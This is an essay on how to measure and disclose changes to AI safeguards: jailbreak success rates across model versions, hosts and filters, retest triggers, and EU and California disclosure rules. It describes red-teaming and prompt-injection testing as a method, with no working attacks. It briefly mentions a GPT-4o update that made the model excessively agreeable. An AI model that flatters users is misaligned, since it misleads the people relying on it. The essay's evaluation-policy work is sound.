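Model versions change or disappear. Both of the GPT-3.5 snapshots that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared in 2023 are gone, so nobody can repeat that comparison. Researchers also can't tell which part of a service produced an answer. A refusal might come from the model's training, a hidden system prompt or a filter.

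Finally, closed services give out too little information. Most return only text, or text with a few probabilities. A model with a 49% chance of complying and a model with a 0.1% chance may both refuse on the first attempt, and a researcher who sees only the refusals can't tell how different the models are.

Researchers can save one version of an open-weight model, run it without any added filters and inspect the probabilities directly. Michaelov and colleagues still accept closed models for existence proofs, which show only that a system did something at least once. A jailbreak that worked on a known date is an existence proof, and a later patch doesn't change the fact that it worked. An attack success rate is usually also taken to indicate how often attacks will succeed in future, which it can do only if the system is stable.

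Researchers who use an open model through a hosting company may not get the version its developer released. Michaelov and colleagues write that such services resolve the versioning problem, but about a third of the hosted Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues audited did not match Meta's released weights. To be sure of the version, researchers have to run a saved copy themselves.

Testing an open model also doesn't test a closed system's safeguards. Tests on a saved copy of Llama can show how an attack works and whether the result is repeatable, but not whether the attack would get past Fable 5's classifiers or OpenAI's account restrictions, because the saved copy has neither. Michaelov and colleagues agree that studies of AI's effects on society should generally use the systems people actually use. For a study of attacks, it is often best to test both the open model, for a result that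 others can check, and the closed one, for evidence about the real service.

### What a paper should record

Lee, Kim and Choi's *MC-CXR* (2026) is a good example of careful reporting, although it is about medicine rather than attacks. They tested whether ten models that can read chest X-rays would abandon a correct answer when given misleading text or images. They ran seven open-weight models on their own computers and used APIs for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

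The researchers recorded the month, exact model names, software libraries, sampling settings and reasoning effort for the API models. They also state that no provider returned a fixed identifier for the model version that answered.

GPT-5.5 later received the same instructions again for 73 of the X-rays. Its answer changed in 5 cases when the X-ray came with a misleading earlier report, and in 8 when it came with a misleading draft note. Answers varied even though the settings were supposed to make them repeatable, so the main results, which come from a single run, should have had error bars.

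Lee and colleagues used this fresh run as the baseline when they tested new instructions. Telling the model to prefer the image over the draft note when the two disagreed cut wrong switches from 56 to 30. If they had compared the new instructions with the old run, part of the difference could have come from changes in the service.

The paper mistakenly describes all three model names as aliases, when Anthropic documents claude-opus-4-7 as a fixed snapshot. The researchers could probably have fixed the version of GPT-5.5 too, since OpenAI lists a snapshot dated 23 April 2026. Readers can discover both points only because the paper gives the exact model names.

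Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) test how well models identify the parts of a phone screen in *MUIAnno*. They acknowledge that API models change and include two open-weight models as a partial remedy. But their account of the experiments identifies the commercial models only by names such as GPT-5.4, with no snapshot or access date.

A paper that reports an attack success rate should record at least:

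- the model identifier in the request and in the response, and whether the provider calls it a snapshot or an alias
- the dates of the first and last requests
- the product, host and type of account
- the system prompt, tools, reasoning effort, sampling settings and any filters the researchers could control
- the attacks, the number of attempts per request, the judge and its version, and how the researchers counted errors and blocked requests
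- for open-weight models, the source of the weights, the download date, the numerical precision, and the hardware and software
- the date on which the researchers reported the flaw, the developer's reply, and the result of any later test

Researchers should keep the models' full responses. They may have to restrict access to working jailbreaks, but other qualified teams should be able to examine them. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat missing information about a model's version as a valid reason to reject a paper.

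### Pinned snapshot or alias

A business that builds on an API often has to choose between pinning a snapshot and using an alias. Pinning keeps old tests valid if they covered only the model, while an alias automatically brings any safety improvements, along with any new weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended specific versions for software in production. In a September 2025 copy, the company said it usually moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, which left customers little time for testing. With newer Claude models, whose names each refer to a fixed snapshot, a business stays on the old version until it changes the name in its code.

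With GPT-3.5, both pinning a snapshot and using the alias carried risks. In the winter after the November 2023 snapshot came out, businesses that had pinned the June snapshot and businesses that used the alias were all still on the June version, which was much weaker. Businesses that tested the November snapshot and chose it themselves had the best protection.

Pinning therefore works best as a way to control when a change happens. The business keeps the current snapshot in use, tests each new one alongside it, and switches when the new one does better on the risks that matter. A small business that will never run such tests may be safer with an alias, because it will at least receive the developer's improvements. It should still check which model the alias points to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed the name gpt-5.6 to Sol, the most capable of three models in that family.

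Providers eventually shut down pinned snapshots. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using a pinned version of GPT-5 mini worried about its planned shutdown because the recommended replacement cost more. This is only one customer's account, but a business should budget for a forced move and test the replacement before the deadline.

The classifiers and routing around a pinned model can also change. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure. Such behaviour is therefore a good reason to test the whole system again.

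### The same model on different hosts

A safety figure measured on one host may not apply to the same model on another. Microsoft applies default filters to all OpenAI models on Azure except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text models, the filters check both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and block material at medium severity or above. Another filter checks the user's prompt for jailbreaks.

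An attack success rate measured through OpenAI's API will probably be too high for a business that uses Azure's defaults, and a rate measured on Azure could be too low for a business that uses OpenAI's API directly.

Two Azure customers can also have different protection, because Microsoft lets them change the filters. They may have good reasons. Varshney (2025) explained on Microsoft's support forum that the default filters can block legitimate messages containing personal information, and suggested a custom filter. Microsoft also warns that content filtering isn't available for some types of model on one of its deployment services.

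A business that serves customers in Polish or Arabic should not assume that the results of a safety test in English apply to them. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filters for the four main categories of harm in eight languages, and says that the filters' quality may vary in other languages.

The filters can also distort a retest if the testers count blocked requests inconsistently. When Azure blocks a prompt, it returns an error instead of an answer. Suppose testers send 200 attacks, the filter blocks 60, and 12 of the remaining 140 succeed. The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, if blocked attacks count as failures. A program that discards errors would report 12 ÷ 140, or 8.6%.

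Hosts also update and retire models on their own schedules. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq automatically moves requests for some old Llama models to newer ones. Amazon's Bedrock kept one Cohere model in service for about eleven months after Cohere retired it from its own API.

### When to test again

OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to measure their applications constantly, because behaviour differs between snapshots. A business should run a full test of its own system before launch, using both attacks and harmless requests. It can then run a small fixed test every week and repeat the full test every few months. The provider's terms may limit such testing, so the business should check them first.

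OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends adding new cases to the test set over time. That helps a business keep up with new attacks, but it also changes the rate even if the system stays the same. The business should keep the original cases as a separate set and report the results for old and new attacks side by side.

Frequent tests will produce false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If the business repeats every suspicious test and acts only when the repeat also shows a change, the chance of acting on a false alarm that year falls to about 12%.

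Some events should lead to a retest without waiting for the next date on the schedule. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers act when a model's behaviour drifts or when they change a component such as a classifier. A business can use similar triggers for its own tests:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new snapshot or announces that an alias will move | The full set on the new version, before switching if possible |
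| The provider announces a change to its classifiers or routing | The whole system, with both attacks and harmless requests |
| The business changes its system prompt, tools or filter settings | The whole system, especially attacks that the change could affect |
| The business moves to another host | The full set, including how the new host reports blocked requests |
| Somebody publishes a relevant new attack | That attack and several variations of it |
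| Refusals or complaints suddenly rise or fall | The fixed set, with an open-weight model as a control |

### What users can learn from a system card

A system card is most useful to chatbot users for comparing models that the developer tested in the same way. It can also show which kinds of harm a model handles badly. A parent might reasonably pay attention to a poor result on self-harm in long conversations, even without knowing how often such conversations happen.

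An attack success rate measures how often a model fails under attack, not how often it fails in ordinary conversations. In tests with difficult prompts, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 8.6% of the time. OpenAI predicted a rate of 0.07% in normal ChatGPT use, more than a hundred times lower, because most people never ask for such content.

People also can't tell from a card how the chatbot will respond to them today, because companies rarely say which snapshot it uses. Some chatbots adapt to a person's past conversations, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, so two people may get different answers from the same version.

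Users should be more careful when they let a model act for them, because an attacker can reach them through an email or web page even if they never try to break a safeguard themselves. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, which is a good reason to prefer it for reading untrusted email, but not to let either model make payments without asking first.

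## What must developers disclose when a safeguard changes, and what should they?

A business can retest its product after a safety patch only if it knows about the patch, and the laws in force in 2026 seldom guarantee that it will. The European Union and California both require some developers to report major changes to their models, but neither generally requires a public notice for an ordinary patch, such as retraining a classifier to block a newly reported jailbreak.

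### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the major chatbots. Article 55(1) places four duties on developers of the most advanced models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to very capable models), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines.

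The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. CSET writes that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, but according to the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, as they explain in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

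Before releasing a model, a company that has signed this chapter gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limitations, and provides the system prompt.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools, a serious incident, and evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. If a deliberate change to the model requires an updated report, the company must finish the report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". After approving the updated report internally, the company normally has five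 business days to share it with the AI Office. The updated report must include a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the changes.

These reports cover classifiers, because the Code counts filters on inputs and outputs as safety mitigations. Making a classifier stricter usually strengthens the case that the model is safe, so it wouldn't trigger an update to the report, but loosening one could. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, its duty to update the report would have depended on whether attacks also became more likely to succeed.

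The same test applies to the system prompt. Any edit makes the copy in the Model Report out of date, but the company must update the report only if the edit materially weakens its safety case.

A jailbreak can trigger an update to a company's safety report even if the patch that fixes it does not. Suppose a company reports that experts needed weeks to get past its safeguards, and an outside tester then does it in an hour. The company's explanation no longer holds, so it should update the report, probably including a description of the fix.

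Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies) and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting let it do) have not changed. A company could argue that a new classifier changes none of them. Another exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. A patched version with the same capabilities might qualify.

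The duty that most clearly applies to an ordinary patch is to keep private records. Companies that sign the chapter must keep an up-to-date, detailed description of their safety mitigations and of how the software components fit together, and must retain it for at least 10 years after the model's release. A new classifier belongs in these records whether it is stricter or looser than the old one. Companies have to show the records to the AI Office only if it asks, and the public doesn't see them. The Code requires a public summary of a Model Report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards.

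The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets out lighter duties for developers of general-purpose models more widely. These developers promise to keep their model documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that plan to build on the model. This could help a business learn about retraining, but it may not help with a new filter because, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, current rules focus mainly on the model, while many changes happen in the system around it.

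### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified version" of one. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

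California's SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change counts. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and other laws.

Retraining a model could count as a substantial modification. Adding a classifier probably wouldn't, because the law defines a frontier model by its training, but it could if the developer's own framework treats classifiers as part of the model. Later training also counts towards the computing threshold. If a developer used 0.97 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.04 × 10²⁶ to retrain it, the total of 1.01 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law.

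Even a developer that must publish a transparency report doesn't have to publish an attack success rate. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The risk summaries cover only catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only those that arise in certain ways, such as through a model's help with a biological weapon. They wouldn't cover a patch that improved a chatbot's answers about self-harm.

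SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, not when it changes its model. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the law when they write that it requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

Letting developers write their own test can make the law hard to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its framework required extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It rejected the group's interpretation of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A vague test for substantial modification could cause the same problem, although this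 dispute was not about a patch.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that publishes an accurate figure and later loosens a safeguard has probably not broken this rule. If it keeps advertising the old figure as current, its defense may be weaker, but only if the figure concerns catastrophic risk.

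Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A jailbreak found in testing wouldn't normally qualify, because most of the law's definitions of such an incident require actual harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits under Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028, so neither could have applied to a patch when it was released in 2026.

| Duty | What starts it | Who receives the information | Does it reach a patch that makes a classifier stricter? |
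|---|---|---|---|
| EU: update the Model Report | The company's safety case becomes materially weaker | AI Office | Usually not, but the jailbreak behind the patch may trigger it |
| EU: keep records of safeguards | Any change that makes the description out of date | AI Office, on request | Yes |
| EU: report a serious incident | Serious harm involving the model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Only as part of the response to an incident |
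| California: publish a transparency report | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | Probably not |
| California: report a critical safety incident | Mostly actual harm, such as a death after loss of control | Office of Emergency Services | No |

### Grok and the missing version record

The Grok case shows what can go wrong without a public record of versions. After the December 2025 reports of sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it is still unclear which version was at fault and which version replaced it.

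A regulator in this position needs to know which system made the images, what the company changed and whether the change protects everyone. A date on an image identifies the system only if the regulator can look up which weights, filters and system prompt were in use at that time.

If a chatbot starts refusing a request it used to answer, the developer may have retrained the model, added a filter or restricted some accounts. Each fix protects a different group of people.

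Testing the current system can't show how an earlier version behaved. If a regulator made 200 attack attempts and all failed, it could be fairly confident that the current attack success rate for those requests was below about 1.5%. It still wouldn't know how often the earlier version had complied, or for how long. Both matter when deciding how serious a failure was.

xAI may have complete internal records, and the Commission may be able to obtain them. But other researchers and the people harmed by the images cannot check that the fix addressed the original fault.

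The newer AI rules would help only in part. The EU Code requires companies always to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists child sexual abuse material only as a risk that companies should consider. If a company found that its model had led to an infringement of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, it would have 15 days to send the AI Office a first report. That report must identify the model and the company's response, and the Code's definition of "model" refers to the relevant version. This is close to what a regulator would need in a case like Grok's, but the company would not have to publish the report.

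### The case for patching quietly

Developers can defend not disclosing a change on the grounds of speed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. If every patch had to wait for one, a jailbreak could keep working for a month after the developer had a fix. A company that retrained a classifier every week would also have four evaluations running at any time.

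This is a good argument against requiring approval or a full retest before every patch, but a much weaker one against requiring a notice, since a developer can release a patch immediately and announce it the same day.

Another worry is that a notice would help attackers. If a developer describes exactly what it has fixed, attackers may look for a variation that still works or try the original method on other companies' models. The EU Code lets companies remove details that would undermine their safeguards, and California's SB 53 lets them redact information to protect cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

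Not announcing a safeguard change hides little from attackers who already use a jailbreak, because they will notice when it stops working. The people most likely to miss the change are researchers who tested the model months ago and businesses that rely on an old result. Developers could alert them to retest with a notice such as "we have tightened the cybersecurity classifier", which would not reveal the prompt that got through.

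Recording so many changes is also a burden. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object that fixed thresholds raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes. Fixed reporting schedules could also take safety staff away from more useful work. A log with hundreds of trivial entries would not be very useful, and the many configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI suggest a complete public log could be very long. But a company that signs the EU Code's safety chapter already has to keep its description of safeguards up to date, and publishing a short entry for each safety-relevant change would add little to that work.

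### The case for announcing changes

The main argument for disclosure is that people keep using a published figure after it no longer describes the system. Abraham and Bucknall hold this view, as do Ristea and Mavroudis, who compare AI services with ordinary software, where public notices of security flaws list the affected versions. A similar notice for a jailbreak would have limited use today because customers usually can't tell which safeguards they are using.

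A software company often delays publishing the details of a flaw because its customers need time to install the fix. The developer of a hosted model has less need to wait, because it can update most users at once. But some customers may remain on an older snapshot, and the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model, so there can still be good reasons to delay publishing the technical details.

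Abraham and Bucknall also point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI systems pose the same risks. These precedents show that such rules can work in industries where technology changes, but those industries may change their products less often than an AI company changes a classifier.

In its position on transparency law, Anthropic argues that developers should update their system cards if they substantially modify a model. It also wants the rules to be flexible and lightweight. Such a requirement would cover a major retraining but could leave out the frequent, smaller patches that gradually make a published safety figure less accurate.

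*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about future models that keep learning from their users. It suggests that evaluation reports should say how long the results are likely to remain valid. It also proposes logs of updates, limits on how far a system may drift from the version tested, and clear triggers for a new evaluation. For today's models, it treats an evaluation as valid until the developer releases a new version. That is too optimistic for a test of the whole system, including its classifiers, because developers can change those without releasing a new model.

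### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
| Drift | The system's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
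| Component | A change to a part of the system such as its prompt, classifiers, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would do the most to get ordinary patches disclosed. It would have required a notice when Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, whether or not the change affected the model's test scores. In a case like Grok's, a dated log would show which filters were in use before and after the reports. The developer would not have to prove that a change was important before disclosing it, so disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would be less likely.

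But a component log can't replace the other two triggers. The update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable came from further training, which Abraham and Bucknall don't list as a component change. The update might not have changed the model's refusals either. A drift test could have caught it, but only if its prompts included ordinary conversations in which a model might flatter someone.

Another problem is that the capability trigger applies to improvements as well as failures. A change as large as the 19-point improvement on gore in GPT-5.5 Instant's May update could require a full re-evaluation, and Abraham and Bucknall do not say whether the developer would have to finish it before release. Making users wait for a safer version would be a mistake. A better rule would let developers release a patch that tightens safeguards and test it fully afterwards, but require them to finish testing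 before they loosen a safeguard.

Regulators would also have to choose thresholds larger than ordinary chance variation. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 5%, and the trigger is a change of 2 percentage points. If the developer tests 500 independent prompts before and after an update, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The trigger would go off by chance about 15% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points and false alarms would be very rare. Abraham and Bucknall describe their own thresholds as illustrative and leave calibrating them to later work.

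Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each raised the attack success rate by 1 point would double it from 5% to 10%, but none would reach a 2-point threshold when compared with the version before it. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall worry that developers would optimise their systems for the tests that set off the triggers, while behaviour outside those tests gradually changed. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret prompts, but accept that neither would remove the problem.

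The component trigger is less vulnerable to this kind of optimisation because it depends on what the developer did rather than on a score. But a regulator would still need access to internal records to discover a change that the developer left out of its log. The proposal also applies mainly to hosted models, because once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can modify the model without the developer's knowledge.

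### A safe harbour for testers

Outsiders who learn from a disclosure that a safeguard has changed may still need permission to measure the effect. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test commercial models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. This would help university researchers whose work might otherwise breach a provider's terms of service.

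The EU Code already includes a narrower protection. Companies that have signed its safety chapter must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A company normally can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

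But companies set the criteria for selecting evaluators, and an academic who uses an ordinary paid account may not qualify. An evaluator also needs both the old and new safeguards to measure the effect of a patch, and the Code provides for access only to current versions. A broader safe harbour would be more useful if developers also kept the previous configuration available to approved testers for a few months.

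A condition that bans all commercial purposes could exclude a security firm that tests a model for its customers, even though its results might be useful to the public. If testers had to notify the provider before their first test, a dishonest provider could treat their accounts differently. Requiring notice after the tests but before publication would avoid this and still give the developer time to fix any flaws.

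### Between silence and full disclosure

A developer could announce a patch immediately and publish the technical details later. The EU Code sets a limit of 30 business days, about six weeks, for outside evaluators' findings, and a similar deadline could apply to a developer's own description of a flaw. A longer delay would make sense if the same attack still worked on other companies' models.

Developers could give regulators more detail in confidential notices. The EU and California already receive some safety information confidentially, and California will publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports from 2027. A regulator could learn which jailbreak led to a patch and ask for evidence that the fix works. However, confidential notices would not help a business that needs to know whether its own tests are out of date.

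Requiring notice of every safeguard change could also produce more notices than a regulator can read. If 15 companies each reported one change a week, the AI Office would receive 780 notices a year. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, partly because they expected the existing rules to require far more specialists. Regulators could ask for immediate notice only when a developer loosens a major safeguard or fixes a severe jailbreak, and collect other changes in a monthly log.

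Publishing dated safeguard versions would help the public most for the least effort. A developer could give each combination of classifiers, system prompt and routing rules a version number, and publish a log entry stating when it took effect, which kinds of harm it concerns and whether it is meant to make the safeguards stricter or looser. The developer could leave out changes that only affect speed or hardware, unless tests showed that they altered the model's behaviour. The system card would then list the safeguard version used to measure each figure, and an API could return the current version number with every answer.

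Readers would still not know the new attack success rate, but they would know when the old one stopped applying to the whole system. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer to report the versions honestly, though an auditor could check the public log against the detailed records that companies keep under the EU Code, without publishing a jailbreak or a classifier's inner workings.
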